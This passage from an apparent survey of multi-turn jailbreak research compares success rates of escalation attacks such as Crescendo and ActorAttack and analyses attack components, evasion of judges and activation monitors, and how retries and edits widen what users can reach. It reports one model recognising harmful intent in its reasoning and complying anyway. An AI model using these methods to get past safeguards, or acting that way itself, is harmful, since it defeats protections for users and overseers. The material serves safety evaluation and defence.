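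Early escalation attacks had very high success rates. *One-Shot is Enough* cites 98.0% for Crescendo on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro. ActorAttack averaged 78.8% across five models from 2024 and reached 60% on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In some cases, o1-preview recognised the harmful intent in its written reasoning and then answered anyway. These results showed that the unsafe region could be reached within a few turns of starting a conversation with the leading models of the time.

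### One attack, several success rates

A paper that proposes a new attack or defence usually reports how older attacks perform on unprotected models, so the same pairing of attack and model turns up in many places. Two papers from 2026 give these results for Crescendo:

| | *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* | Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* |
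|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Goals | 50 from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests | 200 from HarmBench |
| Turn budget | 7 | 8 |
| Judge | GPT-4o; only the top score of 5 counts | GPT-4o; only the top score of 5 counts |
| Model versions | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, undated | GPT-4o of August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 |

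The papers' set-ups look almost identical, yet their results differ on which model is more vulnerable. With 50 goals, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could account for the 10.5-point gap on GPT-4o. The 28.5-point gap on Claude is nearly four standard errors and needs another explanation.

Reported success rates for the same attack may differ because the model versions differ. ActorAttack scored 66.5% on the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its original paper, but Hu and colleagues measured 20.0% on the October release. Rates may also differ because a comparison table can combine results from different experiments. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* lists ActorAttack rates for GPT-4o, Claude and the smaller Llama that match the original paper to the decimal, and it took most of its X-Teaming figures from that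 attack's own publication. Its Crescendo row may also have come from elsewhere.

Differences between model versions cannot explain all of the variation in success rates, because the rates also vary on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose public parameters let every team test the same model. Crescendo succeeded on 24% of goals in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, with at most five turns, and on 45.0% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, with at most eight. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* lists 60.0%. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured 61.0% in *MT-JailBench*, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. The attack itself may also differ between papers. *X-Teaming* describes Crescendo's code as fully closed, in which case other teams had to write their own versions.

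These four numbers are compatible as lower bounds on reachability, though they would conflict as measurements of "how safe Llama is", because a weak version of an attack can miss routes that a stronger one finds. If the judges were right and the goals comparable, the 61.0% result makes the 24% result redundant.

### Which parts of an attack explain its success

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to find out how much of an attack's success comes from the attack itself and how much from how it is tested. They divide every attack into five parts. A strategy sets the general plan, a prompt generator writes the messages, and a refinement step rewrites messages that failed. Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop, and an evaluation function scores the replies. They then ran five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench goals, changing one thing at a time. The five were the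 three automated families above, with ActorAttack under its later name, ActorBreaker, plus Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door, which also escalate gradually.

Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the limited setting, every attack had ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers also scored the replies in two ways, once with the attack's own judge and once counting a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the rates on GPT-4o:

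| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

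Crescendo moves from fourth place to first between the two outer columns. Foot-In-The-Door keeps almost all its successes when its budget shrinks but loses about four fifths of them under the stricter scoring, so most of its apparent strength came from a lenient judge. ActorBreaker depends heavily on its budget, because it normally abandons a route that isn't working and starts another. Crescendo rises slightly under the tighter budget, but a larger budget cannot make fewer states reachable, and the rise is about the size that random variation in the replies would produce.

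One experiment tested which parts of an attack matter by replacing parts of Crescendo with those of the other attacks. Changing the prompt generator made the largest difference, and every alternative generator lowered the success rate substantially. Changing refinement or flow control had moderate effects. The experiment did not try every combination, so this ranking could depend on having started from Crescendo.

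The two strongest generators, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, write each message after seeing the model's previous reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Control engineers call these closed-loop and open-loop control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reacting to the replies may explain the higher success rates, but attacks can also succeed without doing so. In its original tests, ActorAttack reached 80.5% on GPT-4o with fixed scripts and 84.5% when it could revise them. A fixed script is the sequence $u_0,\dots,u_{n-1}$ in the definition of the forward reachable set. When replies vary, a strategy that uses them can do at least as well as the best fixed script, because it can also ignore them.

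Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attack needs a prepared list of strategies. They compared X-Teaming's generator, which works through such a list, with repeated runs of Crescendo's generator on a single strategy, where random variation produces a different conversation each time. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's climbed more slowly, but the two ended with similar success rates.

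Finally, they combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combination beat both attacks on 19 of 21 models, and beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several of them. So on those models, Crescendo's success rate was far below what a user could reach, even though Crescendo was among the strongest attacks available.

### What happens as conversations get longer

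*MultiBreak* uses many scripts, which do not react to replies, instead of a few attack programs. It contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 different harmful requests. To produce them, Song and colleagues had small open models write scripts, tested the scripts on several other models, kept the ones that worked and trained the small models on those.

The scripts succeed more often than single-turn attacks on the same requests, and the gap widens with more turns. Among the five kinds of harm for which single-turn attacks worked least well, six-turn scripts raised success by up to 44.8 points. This comparison favours the scripts, because each had already been selected for success, whereas a separate program wrote the single-turn attacks. It shows that long scripts can reach unsafe outputs that one set of short prompts did not, but it can't isolate the effect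 of length.

A smaller test by Song and colleagues avoids some of this problem. Their trained writers produced new scripts, including longer ones, for 50 requests unlike those in the benchmark.

| Model | Original single-turn prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

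Using several turns instead of one helped the attacks on all three models, though only slightly on DeepSeek. Going beyond six turns brought no consistent gain. The drop on Llama reflects the scripts rather than a smaller set of reachable unsafe answers, since an attacker with ten turns can stop after six. The writers had trained mostly on conversations of two to six turns, and their longer scripts also strayed further from the original request.

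*MultiBreak* also measures what repetition adds. On GPT-4.1-mini, with Llama Guard as judge, scripts succeeded 74.8% of the time in one trial, 85.7% within five and 88.4% within ten. If every script had the same 74.8% chance on each independent trial, five trials would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. The actual growth is much slower because scripts differ: some nearly always work and others almost never do. In general, if $p$ varies from one script to the next,

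$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(1-p)^K\bigr]\ \le\ 1-\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)^K,$$

so putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts overstates what repetition can achieve.

### Whether turns matter in themselves

A multi-turn attack could succeed because earlier replies change how the model treats the last message, or simply because each turn is another chance. If turns were only repeated attempts, a conversation would have one open state with a fixed chance of failure at each turn, and reachability analysis would add little. States such as B and C in the toy conversation are useful only if the transcript changes what can happen next.

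*SEMA-Auto* argues that if a test counts an attack as successful whenever any turn produces an unsafe answer, an attack with $N$ turns gets $N$ chances and should be compared with a single-turn attack that gets $N$ tries. If the multi-turn attack does worse, it is weaker than repeating the single-turn attack. *SEMA-Auto* therefore scores only the final turn. This is a sensible rule for comparing attack methods, but a safety analysis still has to count unsafe answers at every turn.

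The argument makes some high success rates less impressive. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns against 35% for single-turn attempts, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.65^5$, or 88%. This calculation overestimates the effect of repetition because it assumes that all goals are equally hard, but we still can't tell from the two rates alone whether steering contributed anything.

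In other studies, the later turns hardly matter. *PsychJail* (2026), which tests a persuasion-based attack, finds that successful attacks typically succeed at the first turn, with averages of 1.20 to 1.37 turns across four models. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacking model against an AI agent that can use tools. The attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns, and at 73.1% with one turn and a larger text allowance. The single-turn attacker did not use the extra allowance, settling on prompts of about 70 tokens. In *M2S*, another version of the paper that mentioned the Cygnet case, Ha, Kim and colleagues convert multi-turn attacks written by people into single prompts that remain effective.

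A fairer test keeps the content the same and changes only how it is delivered. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) sent each disguised harmful request either as a single message or in pieces, and labelled the final replies by hand. Single-turn versions succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn versions 24.1%. Among cases where the model had understood the request, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

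The average difference between single-turn and multi-turn success is small, but it varies widely between models. Of all the requests that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split across several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single message. Single-turn testing alone would therefore have found 58.3% of the known successes, and multi-turn testing alone 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, every request that worked when split also worked as a single message, and a third of the successes worked only as a single message. A lower bound on what is reachable should therefore count every goal that succeeded in either format.

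Gibbs and colleagues also explain why their method cannot settle the question for attacks like Crescendo, which have no natural single-turn version because they build on what the model has said. The best evidence on these attacks comes from experiments that alter the conversation history. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* kept the final request fixed and found that shuffling the earlier parts of the conversation made the model comply substantially less often, although the content was the same. Inserting a refusal, especially a late one, also reduced compliance substantially. If each turn were an independent attempt, order and past refusals would make no difference.

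The same paper tested its attack, STAR, without dialogue history, making each request a separate single-turn prompt. The success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 94.0% to 68.5%, the largest drop from removing any component. This suggests that repetition and wording can account for most of STAR's success, while the history adds a substantial amount. STAR also edits the stored history, including the model's replies, so its successes show that unsafe outputs are reachable by someone with developer access, but not necessarily by an ordinary chat user.

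Other results suggest that the effect of conversation history depends on the attack. *SoK* (2026) tested the components of ActorAttack and found that adding more routes to a goal raised success only up to a point, while removing the step-by-step reasoning that links the messages sharply reduced it on all four models tested. *APort Vault* (2026), which measures whether AI agents make payments they shouldn't, found a large multi-turn advantage in only one category, attacks with forged receipts. These succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Across six categories combined, multi-turn attempts succeeded about 14 times as often as single-turn ones. Excluding forged receipts, the ratio falls to about two, based on only 27 successes in total.

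For some attacks and some models, then, turns matter in themselves, but the gap between multi-turn and single-turn success rates is a poor measure of how much. In the history experiments, a refusal that stayed in the transcript made later compliance less likely, a point the earlier retry calculation left open. A user who can delete the failed exchange avoids this effect and therefore has a larger backward reachable set.

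### Results on newer models

Hu and colleagues ran the same three attacks on two generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, without applying their own defence. The attack in the last column is a tactic from human red-teaming.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Human red-teaming tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 21.5% | 9.5% |
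| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

Newer models are not always harder to steer. GPT-5 resisted all three attacks better than GPT-4o did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all three less well than its predecessor.

The results for GPT-5 vary with the test as much as those for older models do. In *MT-JailBench*, Chain of Attack succeeded on 81.1% of goals with its original budget and its own judge, but on 11.3% when the budget was limited and three judges had to agree. Under those stricter conditions, X-Teaming did best, drawing out unsafe answers within ten exchanges for 25.2% of goals, followed by Crescendo at 18.3%.

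Song and colleagues tested GPT-5 by replaying conversations that human red-teamers had written against earlier models, and Llama Guard judged 8.7% of them successful. They then used an open model from OpenAI to develop 880 new scripts, and 32.4% of those succeeded on GPT-5 under the same judge. A developer who had run only the old collection would have seen a low success rate and missed most of the unsafe outputs that the new scripts could reach.

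OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to both models, so these rates do not describe their current assistants. Zhang and colleagues note that tests of commercial systems include any safeguards the company runs around the model, such as classifiers and prompt filters, so the rates do not measure the models alone. A company can change these safeguards without changing the model's name, and a route that worked one month may be closed the next.

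## State, moves and unsafe outputs: turning a dialogue into a model

Recorded attacks show which outputs some users have reached, but working out what else a user could reach requires a model of the conversation that also covers untried attacks. To build one, an analyst must decide what the state is, which messages the user may send and which outputs count as unsafe. Each of these decisions can change the result.

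### What a state has to predict

The transcript is the obvious choice of state, but there are far too many possible transcripts for elimination, which checks states one by one. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible 1,000-token transcripts has more than 5,000 digits. The analyst therefore wants a shorter summary that groups transcripts together when the conversation would continue in the same way from each of them.

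*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), which concerns controllers that see only part of a system, gives two conditions for such a summary. It must contain enough to evaluate performance and enough to predict its own next value. Let $c$ be the transcript, $z$ its summary, $u$ the next message and $z'$ the summary one turn later. For a conversation, the conditions become

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid c,u)=\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid z,u),\qquad \Pr(z'\mid c,u)=\Pr(z'\mid z,u).$$

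If two transcripts have the same summary, then after any given message they must be equally dangerous and lead to the same next summaries with the same probabilities. A summary that meets both conditions supports turn-by-turn recursions like the one for $V$. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) develops a worst-case version of this idea and notes that computing with a state always takes less computation than using the full history.

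The transcript passes the test if it includes everything the model receives (such as a developer's hidden instructions) and the model and its settings stay the same. The model's cache also passes, because the model can continue from it alone. The cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token at every layer, which the program running the model stores to avoid recomputing them. But it is much larger than the text, since Llama-3-8B, for example, stores 65,536 numbers for each token.

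A more compact candidate for the state is the list of activations, the numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard language model two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. In principle, the 4,096 numbers at one layer of Llama-3-8B for the last token identify the entire transcript.

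This is of limited help for reachability, because a map that gives every transcript a different vector leaves as many states as before. The last-layer vector determines the probabilities for the next token, but computing the token after that requires the cache, so a predictor with only this vector would first have to recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, which requires the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the existence of a unique answer as settled and computing it as the hard part.

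Rounding also limits this result, because the proof assumes exact numbers. If each of the vector's 4,096 numbers takes 16 bits, there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible transcripts than vectors, and some transcripts must share a vector.

A sentence embedding turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The embedding of the latest message alone fails the test. In the example of the letter about the drain, "another one like that, for the landlord" has the same embedding whether the previous letter was formal or chatty. A window of recent turns does better, but *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can spread an attack over more turns than the window holds.

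Their alternative is a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary $h_t$ and updates it at each turn from the previous summary and an embedding $e_t$ of the user's message:

$$h_t=\text{RNN}(h_{t-1},e_t).$$

They trained it on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. On a test set with 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations, it reached an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.67 for two open-weight classifiers. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that really are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the system flags.)

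By construction, $h_t$ and the next user message determine $h_{t+1}$. However, $h_t$ is weaker on the other condition because the update equation takes in only the user's messages. A conversation in which the model refused and one in which it complied can therefore have the same $h_t$, even though a past refusal changes how likely the model is to comply later. DeepContext is useful for estimating whether a conversation is an attack, but it cannot simulate how the conversation will continue.

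| Candidate state | Size after $T$ tokens | Enough to predict the next turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | $T$ tokens | Yes |
| Cache of Llama-3-8B | $65{,}536\times T$ numbers | Yes |
| One layer's activations, every token | $4{,}096\times T$ numbers | Yes, after recovering the text |
| One layer's activations, last token | 4,096 numbers | In principle, but no efficient method is known |
| Embedding of the latest message | Often a few thousand numbers | No |
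| DeepContext's recurrent state | 2,048 numbers | Predicts itself and a risk score, but not the reply |

### The search for a small state

An approximate state would be enough if it predicted unsafe replies well, and researchers have looked for one in the model's activations. Earlier work found a direction in activation space associated with refusing. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* measured how far Llama-3-8B's activations pointed along that direction during the paper's own attack, STAR. The value was 2.35 for a direct harmful request, then 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. Because 94% of the fall came in the first turn, the change during this attack was closer to a jump than to the steady drift away from refusal that the paper describes.

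This number alone is a poor state. It stayed clearly positive in the strongest ActorAttack and X-Teaming conversations, so an attack apparently does not have to bring it down to zero. It is also low in ordinary technical discussions and creative writing. The paper therefore recommends watching for a falling refusal signal together with a growing influence of an assigned role on the model's activations.

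The paper's experiments on history are also evidence against using a window of recent turns as the state. Cutting the history made the model comply less often, as expected if the attack depends on accumulated context. But keeping the last two parts of the conversation produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, so more context did not always bring the model closer to its behaviour with the full conversation.

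*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests a different one-number summary, which measures how close a model's activations are to those of its usual assistant persona. The experiment used 2,750 opening turns in which a model played various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Closeness to the assistant persona after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at a strength of 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful replies. The measure is less informative farther away, where a model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

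The researchers also conclude that a reply's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest user message. Across 15,000 user messages for each model, an embedding of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The latest message itself depends on what came before, so earlier turns may affect the position indirectly. Still, a position determined largely by the latest message can't account for STAR's result that the same final request gets different answers after different histories.

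The path a conversation takes might be informative even where no single point on it is. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, converted every message into a vector, and tried to predict from the shape of the path whether the attack had succeeded. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 99% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

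Nearly all of that came from conversation length. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failure ran to the limit of eight turns, so a long path meant a failed attack. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them to six, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. The number of turns left belongs in the state when the horizon is finite, but the classifiers in the original result had mostly detected when the testers stopped.

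The early turns therefore contain some information about the outcome, though not much. All the conversations were attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell an attack from an ordinary chat. The experiment also used only one type of attack and one judge.

### Different attacks, different directions

Some work on activations is meant to define the unsafe set as well as the state. If harmful conversations always ended up in one region of activation space, an analyst could define that region as unsafe and compute which states lead to it.

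*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* shows that classifiers based on a model's activations can miss unsafe replies in multi-turn conversations. The researchers trained small classifiers on single-turn examples to distinguish harmful from benign replies, and the classifiers were right on more than 99% of new single-turn examples. They then applied the classifiers to the final unsafe reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had conducted by hand against the circuit-breaker version of Llama. They kept the text of the reply the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received. The classifiers tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens harmful when more of the conversation was present, and with all of it, the reply's activations resembled those of the benign examples more than those of the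 harmful ones.

This would explain the circuit breakers' mixed results. Their training also used single-turn examples, and they held unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. They helped much less against automated Crescendo attacks, which succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the same model without circuit breakers. With circuit breakers, the rate for individual goals ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. The automated scorer's judgments also sometimes differed from the researchers' own criteria, so the researchers conducted the five conversations by hand.

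Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, appear to find the opposite. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three open models of similar size, and also ran matching conversations with harmless goals. For each attack they computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations in the harmful and the harmless conversations. Harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones in later turns, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack, and were easiest to tell apart when the model had the whole history.

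The measurements are compatible because they examined different parts of the conversation and used different kinds of examples. The circuit-breaker experiments examined the model's reply, using classifiers trained on single-turn examples. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their best directions came from multi-turn conversations. Harmfulness can remain readable in the activations even when it has moved outside the region identified from single-turn examples.

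The direction in which the model's representation of a conversation moves depends on the attack. The directions for the three attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming was closer to perpendicular to both. A direction computed from one attack usually worked best on that attack and less well on the others. The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the directions that separated successful attacks from failed ones. A model can apparently represent a conversation as harmful and still comply, so a state would have to include both signals.

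The simplest unsafe region is everything beyond a flat boundary, the states $z$ with $w\cdot z>b$ for some fixed direction $w$. Suppose $w$ comes from one attack, and another attack moves the activations in a direction with cosine similarity 0.2 to $w$. Each step of the second attack raises the score $w\cdot z$ by only a fifth of the step's length, so the activations can move five times as far as they could along $w$ before crossing the boundary.

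However, attacks can have different directions and still share a region. For example, activations could have three coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for the style of each of two attacks. Compared with harmless chats, attack 1 shifts the average by $(1,2,0)$ and attack 2 shifts it by $(1,0,2)$. The cosine similarity between these shifts is 0.2. If every coordinate also has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, a shift of $d$ along the measured direction gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

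| Direction used for detection | AUROC on attack 1 | AUROC on attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1's shift | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Attack 2's shift | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Harmfulness coordinate only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first two rows resemble the pattern in the study, with good detection of the same attack and weaker transfer to another. Yet a single region based on harmfulness exists and works equally well for both attacks. Husieva and Alvarez suggest something similar, a broader harmfulness subspace through which each attack takes its own direction. It is unknown whether real models have such a subspace, because the study is correlational and covers only linear directions. Its three attacks are also too few to show how many more directions a fourth or fifth would add. A worst-case analysis depends on the boundary's lowest detection rate across attacks.

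A second problem with a fixed boundary is that a direction can change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model made increasingly strange claims about chakras. The direction reversed for questions about chakras, so that false answers fell on the side that had marked true ones, but it stayed roughly the same for general science questions. An ethics direction also reversed in a simpler test, where the user had told the model to give the opposite of its real answers.

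These reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so safety research on small models could miss them. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and did not test a harmfulness direction. If harmfulness behaves the same way, the boundary $w\cdot z>b$ would have to change with the context. The direction $w$ would then depend on the transcript, so the analyst would again need the large state they wanted to avoid.

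### Which messages the user may send

An analysis can only cover the messages it allows. Let $\mathcal U_1$ and $\mathcal U_2$ be two sets of admissible messages, with every message in $\mathcal U_1$ also in $\mathcal U_2$. Then

$$\text{Reach}_{\mathcal U_1}\subseteq\text{Reach}_{\mathcal U_2},\qquad \text{Inv}_{\mathcal U_2}(K)\subseteq\text{Inv}_{\mathcal U_1}(K).$$

A user with more moves to choose from can reach more states, and fewer states are secure. A proof of safety against a larger set of moves therefore also holds for any smaller set it contains, and an attack found with the smaller set also works with the larger one.

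Small character edits make the most manageable set of moves. The analyst starts from a fixed message and lets the user change a few characters. In a 100-character message with 95 possible characters at each position, changing up to two gives about 44 million variants. Over five turns, there are about $10^{38}$ sequences. That is too many to test, but the set is regular enough for some mathematical bounds.

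Spelling is a poor measure of how close two messages are in meaning. "The ladder is now safe" and "the ladder is not safe" differ by one character, while two polite requests for the same recipe may have hardly a word in common. Escalation attacks consist of ordinary, correctly spelled messages that differ in content, so a guarantee that covers typing errors in one fixed conversation doesn't cover a user who chooses a different conversation.

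Another option is to allow the messages that known attack programs produce. These are realistic, and an analyst can sample as many as the budget allows. But an attack program built on a language model gives almost any text some probability, so the analyst has to work with the likely messages. Any conclusion then applies to users who behave like the program. It can also go out of date. In the tests on GPT-5, conversations written against earlier models succeeded far less often than newly developed scripts.

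Allowing any text removes that limitation, but it permits about $10^{255}$ possible messages of 50 tokens. It also weakens the distinction between one turn and several, because a single message can contain an imitation of an entire conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that when each Crescendo history, including the model's replies, was put into one user message, the classifiers' verdicts were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. Turn boundaries mattered more in Husieva and Alvarez's study, where merging a conversation into one message generally made harmfulness harder to detect in the activations.

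The single-message version isn't a practical attack, because someone has to write the model's replies, and a user who could write them might not need the model. An analyst who allows any text as a message therefore assumes a user who already knows everything a message could contain. A more realistic set of messages would include only those the user knows enough to write, and that set grows as the model answers.

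### Editing, regenerating and starting again

Chat interfaces offer more moves than sending the next message, and each of them adds something to the state.

| Move | Effect | What the state must also include |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate a reply | The model answers the same message again | The transcript before the reply, and any limit on attempts |
| Edit an earlier message | The conversation restarts from that point | Every earlier transcript the user can return to |
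| Open a new chat | The transcript becomes blank | Whatever carries over from earlier chats |

If the model always gave the same reply to the same transcript, editing would not enlarge the set of states reachable from a blank start, because the user could have sent the edited message in the first place. But editing does change what the user can reach from later states. In the toy conversation, R was the only state from which the user could never get an unsafe answer. A user who can edit or open a new chat can go from R back to A and get an unsafe answer from there, so the invariance kernel becomes empty. In general, if a user can always return to the start, no state is secure unless the start is secure.

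When the same prompt can produce different replies, regenerating raises the probability of getting an unsafe one, so the success rate has to match the moves allowed in the model of the dialogue. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average over all attempts on a goal, success in at least one of $N$ attempts, and success with at least one of several versions of an attack. The average fits a user who has one attempt, but if the user can regenerate nine times, the rate should measure success in at least one of ten attempts.

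Recorded attacks often leave these moves out. Crescendo removes refused exchanges from the conversation, and Ozmen and Majumdar analysed only the path that remained after up to two such removals. If a model complies with a request half the time, and the attacker deletes every refusal and tries again, the saved transcripts will show only compliance. The estimated probability of compliance would then be 100% instead of 50%, so the records need to include the deleted branches.

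Memory between chats can help the defender. If the service keeps a note about earlier chats, like OpenAI's safety summaries, the user can't return to the original starting state by opening a new chat, and the defender can base a refusal on what happened in an earlier one. But a user can still get back to that state by switching to an account without the note.

### Where the judge draws the line

In most experiments the unsafe set is whatever a judge says it is. The judge compares a reply $r$ with a harmful goal $q$ and gives a score $J(q,r)$, and the reply counts as unsafe if

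$$J(q,r)\ge\theta.$$

The score depends on the goal, so the same reply can be a success for one goal and irrelevant to another. An analysis that covers many goals has to treat a reply as unsafe if it reaches the threshold for any of them.

Thresholds vary between studies. STAR counts only the top score of 5, and Ozmen and Majumdar use 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) groups partially successful attacks with successful ones, and notes that JADES, another automated judge, has a threshold of 0.25. The scores on these scales aren't directly comparable, but lowering the threshold on any of them adds states to the unsafe set, so the kernels can only shrink or stay the same.

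Missing an unsafe state and flagging a safe one have different consequences. If the judge in the toy conversation failed to recognise U as unsafe, the calculation would put all five states in the invariance kernel and certify as safe a model that anyone can break in three turns. If the judge wrongly flagged B, nobody would be in danger, but the kernel for the defender who may answer or redirect would shrink from {A, B, R} to {A, R}, and honest users would lose their background information.

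*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies and then tried to fool the judges. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A single opening sentence of refusal accounted for much of this effect. A classifier trained specifically for the task changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, but an attack that used its parameters reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts.

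Searching for the worst case makes false alarms more common, too. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and an attack collects 100 replies and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the errors are independent, the attack has a $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, chance of being counted as successful against a model that never gives an unsafe answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that an attack that generates many samples had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

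For an average success rate the correction is simple. If $q$ is now the share of replies that the judge flags, then $q$ times the precision is the share that it flags correctly. Dividing by the recall adds the unsafe replies it missed:

$$p=q\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If a judge flags 50% of replies as unsafe, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9, the true rate is about 44%. Precision and recall have to be measured on replies like those in the experiment, because a judge may do well on one attack or model and badly on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack for which the choice of judge changed which model looked weaker. Judged by a rule, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judged by ChatGPT, it succeeded on 64% and 36%.

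The formula can correct an average but not a kernel, because elimination needs a verdict for each state and the formula gives only the number of wrong verdicts, without identifying them.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Even a perfect judge of individual replies can miss harm that no single reply contains. Suppose an assistant must not reveal which of eight colleagues is about to be promoted. A user asks whether the person works in sales, then whether they joined before 2020, then whether they work from the Leeds office. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, three answers identify the person. No answer names anybody, and the user could ask each question in a separate chat.

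Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this user an inferential adversary, who wants to learn something. A security adversary wants to make the model produce a forbidden output, and succeeds or fails according to whether the output is in the forbidden set. For an inferential adversary, success depends on what the user believes before and after. If $p_0$ is the probability that the user gives to the correct answer beforehand and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, the leak is

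$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The leading factor $p_1$ makes the same proportional increase in probability count as a larger leak when the user ends up more confident. Increases from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first is a leak of about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

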